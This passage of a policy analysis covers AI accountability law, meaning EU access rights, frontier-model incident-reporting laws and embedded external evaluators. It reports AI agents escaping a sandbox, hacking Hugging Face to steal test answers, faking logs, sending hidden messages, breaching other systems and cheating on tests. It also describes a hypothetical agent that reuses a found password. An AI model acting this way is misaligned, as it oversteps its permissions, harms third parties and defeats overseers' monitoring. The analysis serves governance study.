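Authorities can obtain far more than a customer can. Under Article 74, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, providers must give market surveillance authorities "full access" to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary to their work. An authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Once the postponed rules apply, it can also make a reasoned request for the automatic logs, but only those under the provider's control. The hosting clause can therefore also determine which company an authority has to ask for them.

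National authorities would supervise the payslip tool because the integrator built it on another company's model. If the model's developer had also made the tool, the AI Office would normally supervise it and receive the incident reports. The amendments gave the AI Office useful powers for investigating failures. It can inspect premises, copy records, and order a company to explain its system or retain all the data needed to assess compliance. A retention order could preserve logs that a contract would otherwise have required the company to delete, as the court's order did in the dispute over ChatGPT's logs. To enforce a formal information request, the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day of delay.

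Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can also obtain information through the market surveillance authority. The authority must request the information from the provider or deployer where necessary and pass it on in a machine-readable format. An equality commission could use it to check whether the payslip tool makes more mistakes with one group than another.

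Everyone who receives such information has to protect it. Article 78 requires authorities to respect trade secrets, other confidential business information and intellectual property. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. These limits give companies less reason to resist a request, but they also make it harder for an authority to build a long-term record of failures that others could study.

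None of these duties alone gives researchers or the public access to the data. The Act doesn't require authorities to publish incident reports, monitoring results or logs. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and fines, naming the company and giving the main content, but a decision may come years after the failure. Someone could request an incident report from the AI Office under the EU's public-access law. As in the PTC Therapeutics case, the company would probably have to justify each passage it wanted withheld, although Article 78 would strengthen its case for confidentiality.

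The affected person has slightly better rights. A deployer must tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The applicant could learn from the explanation that an AI summary supplied the income figure, but not how often the tool makes the same mistake.

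### The Data Act and connected products

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users a right to data from connected products, such as cars, tractors and hospital scanners. A user is a person or company that owns, rents or leases the product. The company that holds the data must give it to the user free of charge and send it to a third party if the user asks. A hospital could have a scanner's usage records and malfunction codes sent to an independent engineer, even if its contract with the manufacturer prohibited this.

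A data holder can't refuse to share data just by calling it a trade secret. It must first identify the secret and try to agree with the user on protective measures, such as a confidentiality agreement. It can withhold the data if they can't agree or if the user breaks the agreement. In exceptional circumstances, it can also refuse if protective measures wouldn't be enough, but it must show with objective evidence that disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage. It must give its reasons in writing and notify a national authority, and the user can challenge the refusal. These conditions are much stricter than the trade-secret exception in GSA's June draft.

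The right covers few AI services. It extends to software that a connected product needs to perform its functions, and to virtual assistants, but only for their interactions with such a product. The payslip tool runs on ordinary computers and serves no such product, so the right doesn't cover it. Even for a scanner with built-in AI, the right covers raw and lightly processed data but not information that the manufacturer derives from it using complex proprietary algorithms. The hospital could probably get the images and the error codes, but the manufacturer could argue that the AI's assessment of each image was derived information. An investigator usually needs both the image and the assessment to show that the AI was wrong.

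The Data Act also lets a customer that leaves a cloud service take its exportable data with it, including inputs, outputs and the metadata from its use, but not the supplier's trade secrets. Many hosted AI services would probably count as cloud services. But the customer gets only the data the supplier still has, so the right is of little help once logs kept for 30 days have been deleted.

The Data Act also limits the terms one business can impose on another without negotiation. It presumes that a term is unfair, and so not binding, if it stops a business from getting a copy of data it provided or generated under the contract. A bank could use this rule to demand its prompts and outputs from a developer, but a public agency probably couldn't, because the rule protects enterprises.

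The Commission has proposed changes to the Data Act as part of a wider package of digital laws. The European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating those changes when White & Case reviewed the package in summer 2026.

### Audit rights for banks

Banks, insurers and other financial companies in the EU have stronger rights against their technology suppliers than most customers do. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires all their contracts for digital services to describe the expected level of service and ensure that the financial company can get its data back if the contract ends or the supplier fails. The supplier must also help when a technology incident affects its service, either at no extra cost or at a price agreed beforehand.

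The terms are stricter if the service supports a critical or important function. Suppose a bank relies on the payslip tool for its lending decisions and classifies it as supporting such a function. The contract must then give the bank, anyone it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, which is far more than standard agreements like OpenAI's offer. These rights include copying relevant documents on the supplier's premises, and other contract terms can't obstruct them. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance.

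DORA also requires these contracts to set precise performance targets, which may be the bank's best way to get failure data. The bank could make the share of wrong income figures one of the targets and require the integrator to report it every month. DORA doesn't require the bank to do this, and most of its rules concern outages and security. If the contract doesn't mention accuracy, a tool that is always available but sometimes misreads a wage could meet every target.

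The AI Act largely relies on these existing arrangements. Banks can meet their duty to monitor high-risk systems by following the financial rules on internal governance, and they keep those systems' logs with their other regulatory records. Neither law entitles a bank to data about other customers' failures.

### A test against 480 real incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz examined whether there is visible evidence of duties like these when AI systems fail. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with monitoring, which left 480.

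Software then searched the reports for keywords and other signs that a company had met two provisions of the AI Act, two of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and five of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. For each provision that applied, the software classified the incident as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

| Provision | Incidents assessed | Result |
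|---|---|---|
| AI Act, monitoring after sale | 480 | 77.1% had no evidence of it |
| AI Act, serious-incident reports | Those classed as serious | 82.9% had no evidence of a report |
| NIST, continuous monitoring | 480 | 9.4% had evidence of it |
| NIST, withdrawal of a faulty system | 480 | 57.5% had evidence of it |
| GDPR as a whole | 219 | 92.2% lacked enough evidence to judge |

The study is only a rough guide to how often these duties would have applied. It treated the GDPR as relevant to 219 of the 480 incidents, or 46%. But it assessed all 480 against the AI Act's monitoring rule, which covers only high-risk systems on the EU market. That rule didn't apply until August 2026, so none of these companies could have broken it at the time. In the study, "non-compliant" means that the public reports contained no sign of monitoring.

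That is weak evidence that no monitoring took place, because news stories rarely describe a company's internal checks. The study counted most incidents without signs of monitoring as non-compliant with the AI Act, but for the GDPR it mostly recorded that there was too little evidence to judge. The gap between the recorded non-compliance rates, 77.1% for the AI Act and 4.1% for the GDPR, may therefore come largely from this difference in coding.

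Mumtaz and colleagues also emphasise that incidents detected by companies' own monitoring were more often at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule. Companies' monitoring had detected only 24 of the incidents, of which 21 (87.5%) were at least partly compliant, compared with 24 (5.3%) of the 456 found by journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that well-run companies may be more likely to have internal monitoring, and that the database misses problems that companies fix before anyone hears of them.

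A more basic problem with the comparison is that the software judged compliance with the monitoring rule partly by how the incident came to light. An incident detected by internal monitoring was therefore likely to count as compliant almost by definition, so the large difference is weak evidence that monitoring improves a company's conduct. The study also hasn't checked its automated coding against the judgement of legal experts.

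The finding that outsiders detected 95% of the incidents is easier to interpret, but it covers only failures that became public. A better test would compare public incidents with companies' monitoring records. EU authorities will be able to demand those records, but researchers will have no right to see them under these rules.

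## Incident-reporting rules for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, have reporting duties that no customer contract can waive. Lawmakers designed these duties mainly for disasters, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An error like the misread payslip would almost never trigger a report. In July 2025, only the EU and China required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

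### What each law requires

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category that normally starts at a tenth of the state laws' computing-power threshold. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds the details.

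| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk, normally above 10^25 operations |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same | Same | Serious incident |
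| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining or reasonably believing that one occurred | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
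| What gets out | Anonymised annual report to lawmakers from 2027 | Same, from 2028 | Same, from 2029 | No regular report required |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of the following:

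- Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or unauthorised access or changes to them, that results in death or injury
- Harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one event involving a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or a model that evades control
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
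- Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

If people are in imminent danger, SB 53 gives the developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law's reporting section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a report to the state to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the developer was using the model internally. Under the EU code, a developer must also describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. It must update the AI Office every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

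Customers won't see these reports. All three states exempt them from their public-records laws, so an outsider could not start a dispute like the one in *Argus Leader*. The EU AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives, though *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the office presented an advisory forum with a review that included recent incidents in November.

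Every developer above the computing threshold has to report incidents, but New York and Illinois can fine only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for failing to do so. This limit appears in the text of New York's rules reproduced by IRMI, an insurance publisher, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. For a developer with revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%.

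### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how it happened. OpenAI was testing how well two models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible. Outside investigators found that about 700 agents had taken part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

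OpenAI didn't have to report the breach to California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so deception was the only type of reportable incident on the list that could have applied.

Arnold and Llerena show how hard it is to meet the conditions for deception. The agents broke OpenAI's restrictions, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it. The breach happened during an evaluation, though arguably not one designed to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and stealing test answers falls far short of showing a risk of 50 deaths.

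Later evidence makes the first condition easier to meet. In late August, after Snow had spoken, the outside investigators reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks much more like deception, although it doesn't prove a higher risk of catastrophe. The case also illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main criticism that a developer may not know whether an incident is reportable until someone has investigated it, even though reports are meant to prompt investigations.

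The New York and Illinois laws would probably have produced the same result if they had been in force. Under their "reasonable belief" test, the reporting period can start before a developer is certain, but the developer must still believe that one of the same four things happened. An earlier version of New York's law might have covered the breach. San Francisco Public Press reported in September 2025 that New York's bill required developers to report incidents that had only the potential for serious harm, while California's legislators had narrowed a duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm. New York adopted California's definition in March 2026.

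OpenAI notified the EU authorities, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable there. The EU definition includes serious harm to property, with no $1 billion minimum. The code of practice also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. A break-in at another company fits that description, and no proof of deception is required.

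Bastians and Herbosch also warn that the EU duty may not cover future incidents. The Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a developer that hadn't signed the code could argue that a break-in with little lasting damage didn't count. A developer could also argue that Article 55 covers only models on the EU market. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and the case for a reporting duty would have been weaker if both had been unreleased.

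OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv noted that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't help, because it applies only to high-risk systems under Article 73, as the law firm Freshfields points out.

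The EU has an advantage once it hears of an incident, because the AI Office can demand more information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after gaining enforcement powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the office questioned OpenAI about an incident involving Hugging Face, and asked Anthropic about a model that had entered three organisations' systems without permission. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, so the companies may contest any penalty.

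California's attorney general also opened an investigation, and the state sued OpenAI in November, according to the Los Angeles Times. A court may therefore order OpenAI to produce records that SB 53 did not require it to file.

### How long the affected organisations waited

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, but other organisations had to wait for a developer to tell them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

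In July, an Anthropic model that the company was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The police criticised a delay of about two months.

Faster reporting would have done little to help Philadelphia, because most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Even New York's 72-hour reporting period starts only when a developer learns enough to suspect an incident. A company that monitors its agents poorly can therefore report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline. Regulators could discourage this by requiring every report to state when the incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the affected organisation learned of it, whereas California's form requires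 only the first of these dates.

None of the four laws expressly requires a developer to warn the organisation its agent has affected. Data-breach laws don't solve this problem either. Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that all 50 US states require companies to notify people whose personal information has been exposed, but some incidents, such as a false police tip, expose no personal data. The hacked organisation may also have to send these notices itself, which it can't do until it knows about the breach.

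### GovAI's seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations. The incidents of 2026 are a good test of them.

The first two would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. These would probably make the most difference, because the Hugging Face attack, the Philadelphia tip and several other known cases began inside developers' own tests. New York and Illinois already require large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But these summaries cover risks a company anticipates, so it could write one without mentioning an agent that had already escaped.

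The third recommendation is independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face breach, but on its own terms. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. A public investigator with its own powers could have asked why the warning signs in May didn't stop the tests. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but auditors will check whether a developer followed its own safety framework and the related rules rather than investigate the cause of a particular incident.

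The fourth is more reliable attribution, the ability to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public didn't learn whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward. Requiring agents to carry an identifier would help with accidents in a cooperative company's tests, but it would help less with agents that fake their own logs or people who run a downloaded model and remove the identifier.

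Fifth, GovAI wants rules on what data developers must preserve. The three state laws don't require developers to keep an agent's logs after an incident. Illinois and New York require developers to keep unredacted versions of the documents they publish for five years, but an investigator couldn't reconstruct an attack from those. The EU code asks signatories to keep their records of a serious incident for at least five years, but this helps only if they recognised the incident as serious before the underlying logs were deleted.

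The sixth recommendation is a trial of safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. In aviation, such protection can bring in reports that nobody would otherwise file. But a pilot risks losing a licence over a single report, while a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars may care more about bad publicity or lawsuits than a fine. Waiving a $1 million fine would probably change little, and protection from lawsuits could leave victims to pay for the damage. A narrower version could leave victims' claims intact and only reduce fines for companies that report promptly.

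GovAI wants developers to plan repairs, regulators to check that they make them, and the whole industry to learn from incidents. Today's laws are weakest on sharing those lessons. California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form. If the Hugging Face breach didn't qualify, the report may contain very little.

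### Whether California can fix its own rule

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, is a detailed guide to implementing SB 53. It defends the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. It also concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

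California's Office of Emergency Services can't do much about this alone. SB 53 doesn't give it broad power to make rules, while New York's new office will have that power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York could therefore require longer reports or more dates without a new law, though it probably couldn't drop the requirement of physical harm. In California, the legislature would have to change the definition.

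In November, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed strengthening California's AI rules with mandatory third-party oversight, baseline safety standards and emergency powers to shut down AI systems, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Outside overseers might find incidents that a company wasn't required to report. An emergency shutdown power would be much more useful if the state learned of an emergency in time, which is a reason to lower the reporting threshold as well.

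The best argument for caution is that detailed rules quickly go out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good reason to avoid dictating how a company builds its sandbox, but it doesn't justify a narrow reporting trigger, since lawmakers who expect surprises need to hear about them. Arnold and Llerena suggest short reports for a wide range of events and detailed ones for the most serious.

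### Federal plans

No federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, according to Merken and Scarcella. A model's false tip to the police would rarely meet that test.

In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior Department of War official, in charge of designing a process for reporting them to federal officials. In describing the plan, Hoefer cites no statute or penalty to enforce this requirement, so a developer's lawyers may treat it as a strong request.

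The same month, NIST and two federal security agencies issued voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train or test advanced agents. Under these practices, a control incident occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and thereby breaks or weakens the limits its operator set, even if this affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

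This definition would work much better as a legal trigger than the one in the state laws, because nobody would have to prove deception or predict a catastrophe. It clearly covers the Hugging Face breach. It would probably also cover another case Hoefer describes, in which an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's real website.

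The practices don't treat an event as a control incident if its primary cause was an outsider manipulating the agent, for example through hidden instructions on a web page. This distinction is useful when choosing a repair, but it could cause trouble for reporting because a developer often won't know the cause in the first few days. A mandatory version should therefore require developers to report the event first and classify it after investigating.

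Merken and Scarcella mention a bill in Congress that would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. By early December there were also three broader proposals for a federal regulator, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law. A federal duty could replace the state ones. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let developers comply with a substantially equivalent federal standard instead. New York would still get copies of the federal reports, but California's law doesn't require developers to send the state any.

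### Objections to wider reporting

If the reporting trigger is too broad, regulators will receive more reports than they can read, and near misses make this a real risk. Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If each attempt required a separate report, the few that matter would be hard to find. A regulator could require prompt reports only when an agent reaches a system outside the test, and collect quarterly counts of everything else, along with the number of test runs. An attack by 700 agents should count as one incident.

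Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Hoefer points out that a candid report may reveal what engineers knew and when, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to establish. The European Commission has tried to reassure companies by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But this doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in a report as evidence. The state exemptions from public-records laws also offer only partial protection, because they don't block a court order.

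A report that describes an unrepaired flaw can also help attackers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a previously unknown flaw, and the company responsible for the faulty software needed to hear about it before the public did. All three states allow or require officials to consider such risks before passing reports on. But too much secrecy can keep reports from officials who could use them. Illinois limits access to reports on internal use to officials with a specific need to know, and Arnold and Llerena argue that the information would be more useful to federal officials who deal with national security.

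The most serious objection is that these laws cover the wrong companies, or too few of them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to the danger from an agent, which also depends on its tools, its autonomy and where it is used. The paper cites University of Toronto research in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread. People can run such a model without contacting its developer, so the developer may have no logs and no way to learn of an attack.

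The rules also leave out deployers. Companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model have no duties as frontier developers under New York's law, and Illinois also limits its definition to companies that train models. In the benefits case, neither the agency, the integrator nor the cloud host would have to report anything to these states. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. That would especially help with deployed agents, because the deployer is often the first to see what an agent has done. Small deployers would need a simple form and a narrow list of events, or most of them would ignore the duty.

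### Records needed to investigate an agent

An agent's misbehavior is much harder to reconstruct when it happens at a customer than in the developer's own test, where the developer has all the internal records and no customer contract limits access to them. Suppose the benefits agency gives an agent access to its email and case files. The agent can't open an applicant's tax record, so it finds a staff member's password in an old email and uses it to enter the tax authority's database. The tax authority notices the intrusion 45 days later.

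Arnold and Llerena list questions that an investigation of the Hugging Face breach should answer, including what the agents were told to do, how strong their restrictions were, how long detection took and whether there were earlier warnings. For the tax database, several organisations would each hold some of the answers.

| Record | What it could show | Who probably has it | What could keep it from investigators |
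|---|---|---|---|
| The task, instructions and permissions | Whether anyone told the agent to use the password | Agency and integrator | The integrator's confidentiality clause |
| The model's outputs, including any written reasoning | Whether it knew it was crossing a limit or tried to hide it | Cloud host or developer | Zero data retention, or deletion after 30 days |
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent did, in order | Integrator | Logging that was never switched on, or logs the agent could alter |
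| Login records of the database | What the agent reached and changed | Tax authority | No agreement to share them with the companies |
| Model version, safeguards and safety flags | Whether a control failed | Developer and cloud host | Trade-secret claims, and no contractual right to see them |
| Similar cases at other customers | Whether the developer had a warning | Developer | Other customers' confidentiality |

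Investigators should compare the tool calls with the tax authority's login records, because the agent had no control over those records. The Hugging Face agents faked parts of their logs, which is why the federal practices call for tamper-resistant ones. The model's written reasoning may help to establish whether it meant to deceive anyone, but it is also the record most likely to be deleted under a contract. A developer under zero data retention could truthfully report that its model was involved and have nothing to add. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), when New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she agreed that developers could describe the limits of their knowledge when reporting on a model modified by an unaffiliated company. That is fair to the developer, but the state must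 then find the missing records.

Contracts interfere less with sharing records that still exist, provided the law requires a report. OpenAI's services agreement, for example, lets it use customer content to comply with the law. But the agent that entered the tax database hurt nobody, so the incident would fall below the threshold in all three states. A report to the state or to NIST would be voluntary, so the exception for legal requirements probably wouldn't apply. The developer could still describe the failure in general terms, but it would risk breaching its contract if it attached the agency's emails. A low reporting threshold therefore gives developers legal cover to include the evidence, as well as increasing the number of reports.

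Contracts may also limit what customers can report. California, New York and Illinois all let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so the agency could file a report. Illinois bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting dangers to the authorities, but it doesn't give customers the same protection. If the agency had learned the cause of an incident from the developer's engineers, it might need the developer's permission to pass it on. The US rule that lets hospitals report software hazards despite their contracts would be a good model for a fix.

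Even with that protection, 45 days would be too late for a record that the cloud host deleted after 30. Whoever first discovers an agent incident should have to notify the other companies in the chain, and each should then have to stop deleting the relevant records. For incidents discovered later, the integrator could add tool calls and permissions, with passwords removed, to the six-month log suggested for the payslip tool. Investigators could then establish what the agent did, even if they could no longer read its reasoning.

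## How independent researchers and evaluators obtain data

Neither the standard contracts nor the incident-reporting laws give independent researchers a right to a developer's telemetry. A researcher can work inside the developer by agreement, use the statistics it publishes, apply for access under an EU law that covers the largest online platforms, or collect data without the developer's help. The conclusions a researcher can support depend on who selects the records and who can keep findings from the public.

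### Evaluators who work inside developers

In the past, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's own controls, which outsiders can't see, such as whether its monitoring covers every model it runs.

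Two developers gave evaluators inside access in autumn 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, one of the two groups that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, now had "employee-like access" to the company. Six of METR's staff can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

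A month later OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms differ between agreements. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one version, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes terms from others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

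| Evaluator | Who chooses the data | What it may publish | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, within access like that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Its findings | Anything Anthropic places in the sensitive categories |
| METR at OpenAI | METR, within one large training run and the access OpenAI agrees to | Its findings | Confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI sets the scope, which covers training, testing and internal use | Two reports | Confidential evidence, and some of what employees say |
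| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which decides on each request for more | A report on released models | All results on internal-only models, and other non-public information |

Goodfire will work more like a consultant, analysing the internals of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It also plans to publish some of what it learns.

Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce will likewise report which data it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, and the full version of its findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These rights are valuable because readers can discount an evaluator's conclusions if they know it asked for the monitoring logs and didn't get them.

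Transluce states that its access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Talking to staff can reveal problems that an evaluator wouldn't have thought to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

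None of the announced tasks involves studying failures at paying customers. The assessors at OpenAI will look at training, tests and the company's own use of its models. An evaluator might discover that a model tends to hide its mistakes, but would not learn how many housing applicants lost money because a model misread a payslip.

### What the unpublished evidence changed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) show how much difference private evidence can make. Anthropic published a redacted version and gave METR a fuller one. In the report, Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

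Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the overall risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the right conclusion about the overall risk and still trusted the monitoring too much.

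METR's review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from the internal report and did not examine the underlying logs, so Anthropic had selected even the private evidence they saw. The review took place under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it, though Anthropic did neither.

The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private one added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early-warning threshold.

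METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a broader power than the one it described in October. Limiting redactions to the predefined categories might not have released much more, because Anthropic gives training information as an example of what it can't share. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much they have to take on trust.

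Both differences made Anthropic's position look better in public than in private. Two examples from one company's report are a good reason not to treat published evidence as a fair sample, though they don't prove that it is always too favourable. A published account that mentions few monitoring failures is therefore weak evidence that few occurred.

Preparing data for outsiders can also reveal failures that the developer missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling data that METR had requested. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about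 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

Outsiders can also test a developer's monitoring. According to METR's list of updates, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found several. A developer whose monitoring has such weaknesses can share every failure it knows about and still omit many that the monitoring missed.

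### Developers' studies of their own users

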